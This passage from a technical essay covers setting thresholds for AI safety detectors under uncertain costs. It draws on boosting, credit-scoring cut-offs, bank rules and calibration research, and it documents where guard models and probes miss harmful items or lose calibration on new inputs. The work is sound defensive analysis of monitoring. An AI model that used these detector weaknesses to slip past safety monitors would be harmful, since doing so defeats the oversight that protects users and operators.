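The choice between weighting training examples by cost and adjusting the threshold matters more for some types of model than others. Zhao (2008), in *Instance Weighting versus Threshold Adjusting for Cost-sensitive Classification*, found that the two approaches gave similar results for naive Bayes, logistic regression and neural networks, but very different ones for decision trees, decision tables and rule learners. A likely reason is that weighting one class more heavily in the first group mostly adds a constant to the log-odds, which is the same as moving the threshold,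 while in a tree it can change the splits. Most safety detectors are neural networks or linear probes, so they are closer to the first group.

### Does boosting need costs in training?

Nikolaou and colleagues compared 15 boosting variants, including calibrated versions of some. They first checked the uncalibrated methods against theory. They argue that a sound method should choose both its weights and its votes to minimise the same loss, make decisions that match Elkan's threshold, and treat the costlier class as more important throughout training. Several methods fail the last condition because they multiply the exponent of the loss by the cost. Suppose the ensemble correctly classifies two examples, one with a cost of 2 and one with a cost of 1, each with a margin of 1. The loss is e^(−2), or 0.14, for the first and e^(−1), or 0.37, for the second, so training gives more weight to the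 example with the lower cost.

Three methods meet all the conditions. CGAda puts the costs into the starting weights, AsymAda spreads them over the training rounds, and AdaMEC trains an ordinary AdaBoost ensemble and multiplies its votes by the costs at the end. Multiplying the votes this way is equivalent to moving the threshold. If a share S of the votes is for "harmful", AdaMEC flags the item when λS > 1 − S, or S > 1/(1 + λ). Petrides and Verbeke prove that the same equivalence holds for weighted votes in any ensemble.

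But none of the three produces calibrated probabilities. The usual estimate from AdaBoost multiplies the odds from all the weak classifiers. If ten of them each have a weighted error of 40% and all vote "harmful", the estimate is 98%, regardless of what share of such items is harmful. Nikolaou and colleagues corrected the scores with *Platt scaling*, which fits a two-parameter S-shaped curve to examples held out from training.

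Nikolaou and colleagues tested the methods on 18 public datasets at 21 cost ratios from 100:1 to 1:100, repeating each test 30 times. The calibrated versions of the three sound methods had the best average ranks, followed by their uncalibrated versions and then all the other variants. Calibrated AsymAda ranked first overall, but it used 100 weak classifiers, while the other two typically used about 40. With ensembles of equal size, calibrated AdaMEC had the best average rank at 10 of the 11 ratios reported. They conclude that none of the three is clearly best, but recommend AdaMEC because it is simple and is the only method in the study that needs no retraining when the ratio changes.

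Calibration was essential to this result. Without it, AdaMEC fell behind once one error was more than about 2.3 times as costly as the other. But calibration used a third of the training data, which slightly hurt performance when the costs were equal. Calibrated AdaMEC's advantage was clearest on the larger datasets, where it had enough examples to estimate probabilities well.

These tests cover a wide enough range of costs for many safety detectors. The two classes were equally common, so cost ratios from 1/100 to 100 are also rate weights from 0.01 to 100. In a service where one item in 10,000 is harmful, those weights correspond to harm ratios from about 100 to about 1,000,000. A shortage of harmful examples is the more serious difference from the tests, because it makes calibration harder.

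None of these comparisons tested language-model detectors, but a safety team can apply harm weights to such detectors after training. Kramár and colleagues did this with Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini and could change the weights without retraining the probes.

### When a simple model gains from costs in training

Dmochowski and colleagues show that if some version of the model matches the true probabilities, ordinary training finds it given enough data. Moving that version's threshold is then optimal at every cost ratio. If no version matches them, the best version depends on the ratio, as in their example of two overlapping clouds of points.

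In tests of linear classifiers on real data, using costs in training brought no substantial gain on two small datasets, with 306 and 748 examples. On two larger ones, with about 19,000 and 33,000 examples, a method that minimised an approximation of the total cost did visibly better than moving the threshold. MetaCost did no better than moving the threshold on either of the larger datasets.

They also used records of 1,000 past loan applicants at a German bank, where the profit or loss from each loan depended on the applicant. The average gain per applicant was 3.0 Deutsche Marks with a moved threshold, 19.8 with examples weighted by cost, and 21.2 with the method that minimised cost directly. The standard errors were 18.1, 14.7 and 11.9, so the averages don't show which method is better. A sign test favoured both other methods over the moved threshold (p < 0.01), but it counts only how often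 one method does better, not by how much.

Linear probes are simple models too, so they may benefit more from error weights in training than a detector built on a full language model would. When harmful examples are scarce, heavy weights let a few examples determine most of the result. With 100 harmful examples of weight 1,000 and 10,000 harmless ones of weight 1, a standard formula gives an effective sample size of only about 121. Dmochowski and colleagues warn that this makes overfitting more likely.

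An operator who doesn't know λ can still use costs in training by building several versions, each with a different λ. If λ could be anywhere from 10 to 1,500, the operator could train four probes at λ = 10, 53, 282 and 1,500, each value about 5.3 times the last. The operator could then keep the probes that supply corners of the convex hull and choose among them later. This is practical for probes because they take little compute to train, but training several large detectors this way would take much more.

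### Training for a range or a set of costs

Some methods train a classifier with a range of possible costs. In *Learning with Cost Intervals* (2010), Liu and Zhou fix the cost of a false alarm at 1, let the cost of a miss lie anywhere in a range, and look for a classifier that does well at every value in it. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (Wang and Tang, 2012) says the method trains a support vector machine mainly to reduce the total cost at the top of the range, and secondarily at the midpoint. For a range from 10 to 1,500, it would put λ = 1,500 first and λ = 755 second. Its training objective is therefore close to the minimax cost rule.

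Wang and Tang object that fixing the cost of a false alarm at 1 hides real differences in cost. Suppose one expert estimates that a false alarm costs $10 and a miss costs $1,000, while another estimates $1 and $500. The harm ratios are 100 and 500, so the second estimate looks worse after rescaling. In dollars, though, the first estimate is higher for both errors, so it gives the higher total cost for any detector.

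Their own method starts from a finite list of such pairs of costs, called cost matrices, and looks for the classifier with the lowest worst-case total. It first drops any matrix whose costs are both no higher than those in another matrix on the list. If all the matrices have the same cost for a false alarm, only the one with the largest λ remains, and the problem becomes ordinary training at that λ. The same happens if the operator gives a separate range for each cost and allows every combination, because only the pair with both costs at their highest remains. The method is therefore useful mainly when one side rates false alarms as worse and the other rates misses as worse.

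For the remaining matrices, Wang and Tang prove that the minimax classifier is either optimal for one matrix or minimax for some pair of them. They do this by tracking the total cost along the ROC curve, or along its convex hull if the curve is not concave.

1. For any one matrix, the total cost falls to a minimum and then rises as the false-alarm rate grows.
2. The worst-case cost at each point is the highest of these valley-shaped curves.
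3. Where the worst-case cost is lowest, a single curve may be at its own minimum, which makes the classifier optimal for that matrix.
4. Otherwise a falling curve crosses a rising one there. If all the curves at that point were falling in the same direction, a small step in that direction would lower the worst case. The two crossing curves already prevent any improvement, so the other matrices don't matter.

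In the invented service, for example, one manager puts the cost of a false alarm at $10 and a miss at $200, another puts them at $1 and $2,000, and a third at $3 and $500.

| Operating point | First manager | Second manager | Third manager | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $13,000 | $80,500 | $21,500 | $80,500 |
| B | $23,200 | $34,000 | $14,000 | $34,000 |
| C | $101,200 | $22,000 | $33,000 | $101,200 |

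B has the lowest worst case, although the first manager would choose A and the second would choose C. Sending a random 12% of items to C and the rest to B lowers the worst case to $32,560, where the first two managers' totals are equal. The third manager's estimate does not affect the result.

With 20 matrices, the theorem reduces the problem to 20 ordinary training tasks and 190 tasks with two matrices each. Wang and Tang tested this on ten public datasets with sets of 3 to 20 random matrices and ensembles of up to 50 one-question decision trees. They compared it with training one classifier per matrix and picking the one with the lowest worst-case cost. Adding the two-matrix tasks reduced the worst-case cost on test data by 1% to 37% with three matrices, and by 8% to 52% with twenty.

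Wang and Tang also tried training directly on the worst case over all the matrices. In theory this should do as well, but it usually did worse than either alternative. They suspect that their simple learning procedure couldn't handle so many trade-offs at once. They didn't compare these methods with a single model trained without costs, with its threshold then chosen to minimize the worst-case cost, so the experiment doesn't show whether training needed to use the costs.

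## How lenders set cut-offs when losses are uncertain

Lenders face the same problem in credit scoring. A model estimates each applicant's risk of default, and the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above a cut-off. A miss is lending to someone who defaults, and a false alarm is refusing someone who would have repaid. The lender doesn't know how much a given default will cost, but it has records of past defaults and knows that it can't lose more than it lent.

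### The cut-off for a single loan

Let R be the return on a good loan and L the share of a bad loan that the lender loses, both as fractions of the amount lent. An applicant who defaults with probability p brings an expected profit of (1 − p)R − pL. The lender should therefore refuse when

p ≥ R / (R + L).

This is Elkan's rule with a harm ratio of λ = L/R.

Verbraken, Bravo and colleagues (2014), in *Development and application of consumer credit scoring models using profit-based classification measures*, show how to calculate both quantities. A loan with M equal instalments and an interest rate of r per instalment returns

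R = rM / (1 − (1 + r)^(−M)) − 1.

Thirty monthly instalments at 1.5% a month give a return of 25%. To find L, the lender multiplies the amount outstanding at default by the share it never recovers, and divides the result by the original loan. If a borrower defaults while owing €800 of a €1,000 loan, and the lender recovers half of the €800, L is 0.4.

With R = 0.25, the cut-off is 20% if defaulters repay nothing and 48% if the average default costs 27.5% of the loan. L can't exceed 1, so the harm ratio can't exceed 1/R, which is 4 here and would be 20 for a loan with a 5% return.

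Lenders can still get the ratio wrong by double counting. Verbeke, Olaya and colleagues (2021) warn in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Causal Classification* that analysts often count the benefit of catching a bad case twice, once as a benefit and again, as a missed opportunity, in the cost of failing to catch it. If a lender counted L twice in this way, its cut-off at an average loss of 27.5% would fall from 48% to 31%, and it would refuse many profitable customers. They recommend, as Elkan does, measuring everything from one baseline, such as granting every loan.

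### Expected maximum profit

With that baseline, a cut-off t changes the profit per applicant, as a fraction of the amount requested, by

profit(t; L) = L · π · (hit rate) − R · (1 − π) · (false-alarm rate),

where π is the share of applicants who would default. Refusing a defaulter saves L, and refusing a good customer gives up R. Verbraken and colleagues treat R as constant because loans with similar terms earn similar returns. They treat L as random because recoveries range from nothing to the whole loan.

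In their data, a large share of defaulters eventually repaid everything, a smaller share repaid nothing, and the rest were spread roughly evenly in between. They therefore use a distribution with three parts:

- L = 0 with probability p₀,
- L = 1 with probability p₁,
- L uniform between 0 and 1 with the remaining probability, 1 − p₀ − p₁.

The *expected maximum profit*, or EMP, is the average over this distribution of the profit at the best cut-off for each L:

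EMP = p₁ · max profit(t; 1) + (1 − p₀ − p₁) · ∫ max profit(t; L) dL,

where each maximum is over t and the integral runs from 0 to 1. There is no term for p₀, because a lender who loses nothing on defaults should grant every loan and gains nothing from the model.

Each lender can fit p₀ and p₁ to its own records. *empCreditScoring* (Bravo, vanden Broucke and Verbraken), the documentation of a software package for the measure, gives preset values of p₀ = 0.55, p₁ = 0.1 and R = 0.2644. With these values, a lender loses an average of 27.5% of the loan when a borrower defaults.

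In this invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants who each want to borrow €1,000, and 200 of them would default. The lender earns 25% on good loans and uses the package's values for p₀ and p₁. Its model has two useful cut-offs. The table shows how much the lender gains or loses with each, compared with granting every loan.

| Policy | Defaulters refused | Good customers refused | Gain at L = 0 | Gain at L = 0.275 | Gain at L = 1 |
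|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant every loan | 0 | 0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Lenient cut-off | 60 | 48 | −€12,000 | €4,500 | €48,000 |
| Strict cut-off | 110 | 168 | −€42,000 | −€11,750 | €68,000 |

The lenient cut-off gains €60,000 × L − €12,000, so it is worth using once L exceeds 0.2. The strict cut-off gains €110,000 × L − €42,000 and overtakes the lenient one at L = 0.6. These are the break-even points of the convex hull, expressed as losses instead of harm ratios. Calculating the EMP then takes three steps.

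1. At L = 1, the best gain is €68,000. Its probability is 0.1, so it contributes €6,800.
2. Between 0 and 1, the best gain is zero up to 0.2, then follows the lenient line up to 0.6 and the strict line after that. The areas under the two lines are €4,800 and €18,400. Multiplied by 0.35, their sum contributes €8,120.
3. The total is €14,920, or about 1.5% of the amount requested.

The measure excludes the part of the ROC curve that would be worth using only if L exceeded 1. Verbraken and colleagues illustrate the effect with four invented curves, all with an AUC of 0.65. At a default rate of 20%, the curves' EMPs range from 0.76% to 1.65%.

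### Results on two loan portfolios

Verbraken and colleagues tested the measure on loans that a government organisation granted to very small businesses between 1997 and 2007. One dataset had 37,492 loans to new borrowers, 30.56% of whom defaulted. The other had 103,466 loans to returning borrowers, with a default rate of 20.47%. In both, the average loan was a little over €1,100. They held back a fifth of each dataset for testing and compared three ways of choosing a model and its cut-off. The first maximised accuracy. The second chose the model by AUC and set the cut-off from the ratio of the error costs. The third chose the model by EMP and used the EMP calculation to set the share of applicants to refuse. The table gives total profit on the test data.

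| Model and borrowers | Accuracy | AUC and cost ratio | EMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, new | €718,304 | €719,754 | €764,680 |
| Neural network, returning | €3,751,123 | €3,662,233 | €3,781,266 |
| Logistic regression, new | €691,468 | €691,468 | €691,485 |
| Logistic regression, returning | €3,648,778 | €3,528,172 | €3,687,437 |

EMP came first every time, but its lead over the second-best method was as small as €17 and as large as 6%. For new borrowers, selecting by AUC or EMP gave the same neural network, so the difference of about €45,000 between them came entirely from the cut-off.

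Part of that lead may come from how finely each method searched for a cut-off. All eight cut-offs in the accuracy and AUC columns are multiples of 0.1, while those for EMP are 0.61, 0.67, 0.82 and 0.84. If the other methods could choose only from a coarse grid, a finer one might have closed much of the gap. Each comparison also used a single test set, and the paper gives no error bars.

EMP values are not comparable between portfolios. The neural network separated good and bad borrowers much better in the returning group (an AUC of 0.827 against 0.683), but its EMP was lower there (2.3% against 3.0%) because that group had fewer defaults to avoid.

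### Why it doesn't give a single cut-off

In the worked example, the lender reaches an average gain of €14,920 only if it knows L before it sets the cut-off. It would grant every loan when L is low and switch to the strict cut-off when L is high. A lender that has to choose one cut-off in advance earns much less. For a fixed cut-off only the average loss matters, as only the average of λ did before. At 0.275, the best choice is the lenient cut-off, with an expected gain of €4,500, less than a third of the EMP. (Minimax regret also selects it.)

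Höppner, Stripling and colleagues (2017) make this explicit in *Profit Driven Decision Trees for Churn Prediction*, which uses a version of the measure for customers who may leave a company. Their formula writes the threshold inside the integral as a function of the unknown quantity. Verbraken and colleagues themselves describe EMP as an upper bound on what a company can earn from its model.

Their results suggest how far a lender's gain may fall below the bound. They report profits without any model of €671,712 for new borrowers and €3,375,666 for returning ones. The published rows for this baseline count the loans in the whole dataset, but the sizes of the profits are consistent with the test set alone. If the profits do come from the test set, the neural network with the EMP cut-off gained about 1.1% of the amount lent to new borrowers, compared with an EMP of 3.0%, and about 1.7% for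 returning borrowers, compared with 2.3%.

Verbraken and colleagues derive a cut-off from the measure by averaging the share of applicants refused at the best cut-off for each L, then setting the cut-off to refuse that average share. But the average of the best choices need not be the best single choice. In the example, the average share is 8.2%, while the lenient cut-off refuses 10.8%. If the lender reached 8.2% by applying the lenient cut-off to a random three-quarters of applicants, its expected gain would fall from €4,500 to about €3,400. If p₀ were 0.75, the average loss would be 17.5% and the lender should grant every loan, but under this method it would still refuse 5.1% of applicants.

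EMP can also rank models wrongly for a lender with a fixed cut-off. Suppose a rival model has one useful cut-off, which refuses 100 defaulters and 100 good customers. Its EMP is about €17,300, higher than the first model's €14,920, but at the average loss it gains only €2,500, compared with the first model's €4,500. EMP is the right measure for a lender that must buy a model now but will learn the loss rate before it sets the cut-off. A lender that won't learn the loss rate in time should compare the models at the average loss.

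### Sensitivity tests and random shocks

Because the inputs are estimates, Verbraken and colleagues also tested how errors in them affect profit. They varied R from 50% to 150% of its estimated value in steps of 5%, and replaced their distribution for L with two standard ones. Using the wrong distribution reduced profit the most, by about 10% for returning borrowers in one case. Overestimating R also reduced profit significantly, while underestimating it did little harm and sometimes increased profit slightly.

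Errors in estimating R have a similarly asymmetric effect on the invented lender. If it overestimates R by half, it uses the lenient cut-off only when L exceeds 0.3, so at an average loss of 0.275 it grants every loan and gives up the €4,500. If it underestimates R by half, the two break-even points fall to 0.1 and 0.3, and it still chooses the lenient cut-off. An operator can run the same check on any detector by varying each harm weight separately and noting when the chosen operating point changes.

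Garrido, Verbeke and Bravo (2017), in *A Robust Profit Measure for Binary Classification Model Evaluation*, propose a later measure, R-EMP, that builds the uncertainty into the score by adding a random shock to L. The shock represents events such as a recession or a fall in the value of collateral. In their simulations, it has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 45% of L.

In 100 simulated samples, models chosen by R-EMP earned 79.6% of the maximum profit on average, compared with 79.8% for models chosen by EMP and 42.2% for models chosen by AUC. R-EMP did better than EMP in 57 samples and worse in 43, a split that could easily be due to chance.

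They then used each measure to select variables for a logistic regression on about 40,000 small-business loans from a Chilean lender. For loans from the same years as the training data, R-EMP led to the highest profit in eight years out of nine. In 2002, a year of severe downturn, it was the only measure with a positive average profit, at €1,776, compared with a loss of €2,686 for EMP. On later loans the advantage almost disappeared. The average profit was €51,930 with R-EMP and €51,732 with EMP, with standard deviations of about €9,000 and €10,000 respectively.

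Garrido and colleagues also tested cut-offs, but some of the published figures can't be right. Refusing 291 of 4,566 loans can lower accuracy by at most 6.4 percentage points, but their table shows it falling from 80.2% to 58.2%.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from the shocks. A shock with a mean of zero doesn't change the average loss, so it doesn't change the expected profit of any fixed cut-off. It changes R-EMP only because R-EMP assumes the lender will adjust the cut-off after each shock. R-EMP therefore gives higher scores to models that would be useful to a lender that can adjust its cut-off, and it doesn't make a fixed cut-off more cautious.

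### Margins of conservatism and downturn losses

Bank regulators build in caution more directly, by raising the estimate itself. Large banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against loan losses. The European Banking Authority (EBA) sets out how these banks should estimate the probability of default and the *loss given default*, the share of the outstanding debt that a bank loses when a borrower defaults.

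Under the EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017), banks must match their default probabilities to the long-run average default rate. For losses, they must use the long-run average or an estimate for an economic downturn, whichever is more conservative. Mondaq's *EU Final Draft Technical Standards on Estimating and Identifying an Economic Downturn* explains that a downturn's severity is measured by the worst values of relevant economic factors in a given historical period, so the benchmark is based on observed conditions rather than a hypothetical worst case.

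Banks with enough loss data from the downturn must base their estimate of downturn loss given default (LGD) on those data, according to Better Regulation's *Downturn LGD estimation for a considered downturn period* (2019), which reproduces the EBA's text. Banks that have no such data and can't estimate the downturn's effect by the prescribed alternative may use another method, but they must then add a *margin of conservatism*, an increase in the estimate to allow for its weaknesses. Better Regulation's *Downturn LGD estimation where observed or estimated impact is not available* (2019) requires this margin to be "strictly positive to account for the missing data".

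Suppose the invented lender's average loss of 27.5% rises to 40% in a downturn, and it adds a margin of 5 points for poor data. This raises L to 0.45 and lowers its cut-off from 48% to 36%. The lenient option is still the better of its two available cut-offs, because the strict one is better only if L exceeds 0.6. The lender can therefore tell a critic that even its stressed estimate wouldn't change the decision.

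However, these rules govern how much capital a bank holds, not whom it may lend to, and the two decisions justify different amounts of caution. Overestimating losses makes a bank hold more capital than it needs, which a regulator may gladly accept, but when a bank sets a cut-off, the same error makes it turn away good customers. If the lender used L = 1 to be safe and the average loss stayed at 27.5%, the strict cut-off would leave it €16,250 worse off than the lenient one.

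Banks also complain about the burden of the capital rules. An EBA discussion paper (2026) considers simpler approaches to margins of conservatism and downturn estimates. AFME, an association of banks and other financial firms, warns in its *Response to EBA discussion paper on simplifying the credit risk framework* (2026) that "excessive conservatism" could discourage banks from using the simpler approaches and from measuring risk closely. AFME has an interest in lower requirements, but its argument also applies to some extent to safety detectors. If the margin is so large that it determines the result, a team has little reason to improve the estimate it is added to.

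### What refused applicants would have done

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Its repayment records therefore cover only applicants approved under earlier rules, and a model trained on those records may predict poorly for everyone else. Methods that try to correct for the missing outcomes are called *reject inference*.

The bias can hide a real risk. Suppose a lender has refused applicants without a steady job unless they had other strengths, such as a wealthy relative who informally promised to help. If the records don't include those strengths, the accepted applicants without steady jobs will appear to repay as well as anyone else. A new model trained on these records will then approve applicants who have neither a steady job nor those strengths.

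A simple correction is to assume that refused applicants would have defaulted as often as accepted ones with the same score. For example, if a lender accepted 60 of 100 applicants with equal scores and 6 of those 60 defaulted, the correction puts the whole group's default rate at 10%. That is right if the 40 refusals depended only on the recorded data or on chance. But if loan officers refused people for good reasons that they never recorded, the refused applicants might have defaulted at a rate of 30%, which would make the group's rate 18%. The accepted loans fit both possibilities equally well, so the lender can't tell from them alone which is true.

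The lender can still calculate limits on the group's default rate, which is at least 6%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, and at most 46%, if none would have. With R = 0.25 and an average loss of 27.5%, the cut-off is 48%, so the lender should accept the whole group wherever the rate lies between those limits. If defaulters repaid nothing, the cut-off would be 20%, and the decision would depend on how many of the refused applicants would have repaid.

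A lender can replace the assumption with evidence by granting loans to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. Suppose it lends €1,000 to each of 100 such applicants and 60% default. It then loses an average of €65 per loan, so the experiment costs about €6,500 and measures the default rate to within about 10 percentage points. The lender would lose at most €100,000, if no borrower repaid anything.

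Refusals also limit the evidence for profit measures. Verbraken and colleagues used data only on loans that the organisation had granted. The profits they report are therefore what a further screen would have gained among people who had already passed an earlier one, and may not apply to all applicants.

The EBA's guidelines require banks to check whether their lending standards changed during the period their data cover. If the standards changed, banks must compare the data from before and after the change and analyse the possible bias in their estimates. To do the same, the operator of a safety detector would have to record which detector and threshold it was using when it collected each example.

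### How far the comparison with AI safety holds

Lenders and safety teams can use the same cut-off rule, but lenders have far better data to put into it. The returning-borrower dataset includes about 21,000 defaults. If their losses varied as much as the distribution the package uses by default implies, the average loss would be known to within about half a percentage point. An operator of a safety detector may have a few hundred confirmed misses, possibly with none of the worst kind among them. If one miss in 10,000 does most of the harm, there is a 90% chance that a sample of 1,000 misses contains none of that kind, and the average harm calculated from such a sample would be far too low.

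The lack of an upper bound matters just as much. Suppose the safety team applies the lenders' distribution to the invented service with operating points A, B and C, and assumes that 55% of misses do no harm, 10% do the worst possible harm, equal to M false alarms, and the rest fall evenly in between. The average harm ratio is then 0.275 × M. The service should use A if M is between about 30 and 227, B if it is between 227 and about 2,900, and C if it is higher. A lender knows M because it is the size of the loan divided by the return, but a safety team has to guess it, and assuming a distribution of harms below M adds almost nothing to that guess.

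Lenders also measure both errors in money, so a change of unit can't change their choice. They usually know the return on a good loan quite accurately. That figure leaves out later loans a refused customer might have taken, but it is much better than any available figure for the loss from a blocked request.

Lenders also benefit from scale. With 100,000 loans of about €1,150 each, no single default matters much, so the average loss is a sensible guide unless many borrowers default together. A safety team can't rely on the average if a single miss could do more harm than all the others combined.

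The comparison with lending is closest for refusals, because nobody sees what a blocked user would have done with the answer, just as nobody sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If developers train new detectors only on exchanges that earlier ones allowed, they face the same bias as lenders. But they have one advantage, since reviewers can still read a blocked request and tell whether it sought prohibited help, though not whether an answer would have led to damage. A shadow deployment like Anthropic's also lets reviewers read the answers that a new detector would have stopped.

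Random approval, the lenders' most reliable remedy, is poorly suited to safety classifiers. The hypothetical lender can lose at most €100,000 on its experiment, whereas a safety team that releases blocked requests at random can't cap the damage. Random release would be reasonable for requests where the worst outcome is mild, such as rude language, but hard to defend for requests about weapons.

Lenders lack outcomes only for the people they refuse, but a safety team may also lack them for the items its detector lets through, which are nearly all its traffic. A lender notices when an accepted borrower stops paying, whereas an attacker who gets a harmful answer has no reason to report it. Random review would also find few of these cases. At operating point B, about 16 of the 998,000 items that pass each day are harmful, so a reviewer who read 10,000 of the passed items at random would find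 0.16 harmful ones on average.

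## How calibration errors and later changes move the operating point

The break-even ratios, budgets and cut-offs in the earlier sections assume that a detector will perform in use as it did in testing. This assumption can fail because the scores never matched the frequencies they were meant to represent, or because the guarded model, the traffic or the attackers changed after deployment. In either case, an unchanged threshold may correspond to a harm ratio that nobody chose.

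### One set of scores for every harm ratio

Calibrated scores are especially useful to an operator who doesn't know λ, because the operator can train the detector now and set the threshold later by Elkan's rule. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, prove that if the calibration is perfect, no other threshold on the same scores has a lower expected cost, whatever λ turns out to be.

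The guarantee covers the threshold but not the quality of the detector. In the invented service, one item in 10,000 is harmful, so a detector that gives every item a score of 0.0001 is perfectly calibrated. Elkan's rule then flags nothing when λ is below 9,999 and everything when it is above. No other rule could do better with those scores, but they don't help separate harmful items from harmless ones.

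*Omniprediction* offers a stronger guarantee. An omnipredictor is a single set of scores that can be used with many loss functions. With the right threshold for each loss, it does about as well as the best model in some comparison class, even one trained for that loss alone. According to Rothblum and Yona, Gopalan and colleagues showed in 2021 that such predictors exist for all convex losses, using *multicalibration*, which requires scores to be calibrated within many overlapping groups as well as overall. An omnipredictor would make it unnecessary to train several simple probes at different values of λ. But the guarantee weakens when the loss changes steeply with the prediction, as it does when λ is large.

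*U-calibration* is a weaker requirement than calibration. It limits how much worse people can do by trusting the forecasts than by always making the same choice, however they weigh misses against false alarms. A detector with a small U-calibration error therefore never does much worse, at any harm ratio, than the better of flagging nothing and flagging everything. Medical researchers call a model clinically harmful if it does worse than the better of those two policies at some threshold.

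"Much worse" has to be interpreted carefully when λ is large, because the definition scales the harm weights to a fixed maximum. If a miss has weight 1 and λ is 10,000, a false alarm has weight 0.0001. A regret of 0.001 per item is then equivalent to ten false alarms per item, even though the number looks tiny.

### Moving the threshold when the scores may be wrong

Suppose the operator knows only that every score is within α of the true frequency of harm. An item with score p then has a probability of harm between max(0, p − α) and p + α. Under Dominitz and Manski's midpoint rule, the operator minimises worst-case regret by flagging the item when the midpoint of this range reaches Elkan's threshold, t = 1/(1 + λ).

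If p is at least α, the midpoint is p and nothing changes. If p is smaller, zero cuts off the bottom of the range and the midpoint rises to (p + α)/2. The threshold on the score is therefore

- t, if t is at least α (and at most 1 − α);
- 2t − α, if t is between α/2 and α;
- 0, so that the service flags everything, if t is below α/2.

Rothblum and Yona prove that these thresholds minimise the worst-case regret. In their example, the threshold is 0.05 (λ = 19) and a person has a predicted risk of 0.04. With perfect calibration, a doctor should not treat this person. If the predictions can be off by 6 percentage points, the formula lowers the threshold to 0.04, and if they can be off by 10 points, the doctor should treat everyone.

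Researchers more often report the *expected calibration error*, which averages the gap between score and frequency over all items. A bound on the average allows large errors on some items, so the threshold needs a larger adjustment. Once t falls below α, Rothblum and Yona's formula simplifies to a threshold of 1 − αλ, which reaches zero at λ = 1/α. With an expected calibration error of 1.5%, which is good for a published guard model, a service following the formula would flag practically everything at any λ above 67.

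That advice would be very bad for the invented service. At λ = 1,000, flagging everything produces 999,900 false alarms a day, while flagging nothing does as much harm as 100,000 false alarms. The rule is meant to cover every possible kind of traffic, including traffic in which harm is common, but the operator knows that harm is rare. The theorem is more useful as a warning that an average calibration error of a percent or two guarantees almost nothing at high harm ratios.

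Rothblum and Yona tested their thresholds on 2,159 patients with brain injuries, 23% of whom died within six months. When they trained the model on little data, the adjusted thresholds gave better results than the standard ones. With more training data, assuming a large error made the results worse. Thresholds based on the maximum error often did worse too, because they applied the largest errors, which occurred among the few patients with high predicted risks, to everyone. The adjustment helped most with patients who had been short of oxygen. The model was poorly calibrated for them, and at some standard thresholds it did worse than using no model. Assuming an average error of 20 points removed that harm.

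### Why very small probabilities are the hardest to calibrate

When λ is 1,000 or more, Elkan's threshold is below 0.001. A calibration error of one percentage point hardly matters for an item scored 0.5, but an item scored 0.001 could then have a true risk eleven times its score.

Checking such scores takes a lot of labelled data. Among 10,000 items that a detector scores at 0.001, about 10 should be harmful. Even if reviewers find exactly 10, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency is almost four times the lower end. To show with 95% confidence that the harmful fraction of a group of items is below the threshold for λ = 10,000, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 of them and find nothing harmful.

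Reviewers' mistakes also limit how accurate calibration can be. If reviewers wrongly label one in 500 harmless items as harmful, the measured frequency of harm will stay near 0.2% or above, even among items that carry no risk. An operator who calibrates against those labels will overstate the risk of the safest traffic.

The problem remains when half the items in a test set are harmful. Small probabilities are rare in such a set, but the operator has to adjust the scores to the prevalence of real traffic by multiplying the odds by π/(1 − π). In the invented service, a score of 0.99 on the balanced scale becomes a probability of just under 1%. On the balanced scale, the thresholds for λ = 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are 0.999, 0.990, 0.909 and 0.5. Separating λ = 10 from λ = 100 therefore requires telling a score of 0.999 from one of 0.990, and harmless examples rarely score that high.

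### What guard models' scores look like

Some guard models' scores are too extreme to make such distinctions. In an extreme case, the reasoning guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* scored nearly every item at almost exactly 0 or 1. This near-certainty was not justified, since its F1 score on harmful answers, which combines the hit rate with the share of flags that are correct, was only about 77 out of 100. Regenerating the guard's reasoning changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% on images, so averaging over several attempts would probably add few intermediate scores.

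Recalibration can correct the probabilities assigned by saturated scores, but it can't separate items that share the same score. Suppose a detector has only the operating point B, with 2,000 false alarms and 16 misses a day. Its calibrated scores are 4.0% for flagged items and 0.0016% for the rest. Elkan's rule then selects B for every λ from about 24 to 62,000. A detector with graded scores could also offer A and C, and would switch between the three points at λ = 62.5 and λ = 800.

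The same paper presents a guard that gives its score in a single pass, without reasoning. Dividing all its log-odds by one constant reduced its expected calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. Excluding the half of cases with the least confident scores lowered its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%. The paper tested only one reasoning guard, and the two guards also have different underlying models, so the results don't show that reasoning always saturates scores.

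Good calibration on familiar inputs may not carry over to new ones. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small public guard model, had an expected calibration error of 2 to 9 points on standard tests with prompts and answers. Its error was 40 to 49 points on records of AI agents at work and on tests with user-written policies. Every public guard they tested had an error above 30 points on at least one of these newer kinds of input.

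They then trained their own version, UniGuard, with an extra penalty for miscalibration. The training data present each safety example in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent's log. The penalty applies when the model's confidence on one form differs from the average probability it gives the right answer on the others, and it is twice as heavy for overconfidence as for underconfidence.

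To test whether this mattered in practice, Pham and colleagues let the guard decide only the cases where its confidence met a threshold and sent the rest to a reviewer. They set the threshold so that the guard would decide at least 80% of the cases in their development data, then kept it for three new benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Decided by the guard, no penalty | F1 on those cases | Decided by the guard, with penalty | F1 on those cases |
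|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent records (ATBench) | 34% | 87.5 | 73% | 75.0 |
| Policy violations (PolicyGuardBench) | 42% | 79.9 | 78% | 67.2 |
| User-written policies (DynaBench) | 41% | 85.4 | 76% | 82.3 |

Without the penalty, a team that had hired reviewers for 20% of cases would have received 58% to 66% of them. That version decided only the easiest cases, so its higher F1 scores don't show that it was a better detector. When both versions had to decide every case, their F1 scores differed by at most about two points, so the penalty mainly kept the threshold in roughly the right place.

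### When the guarded model changes under a frozen probe

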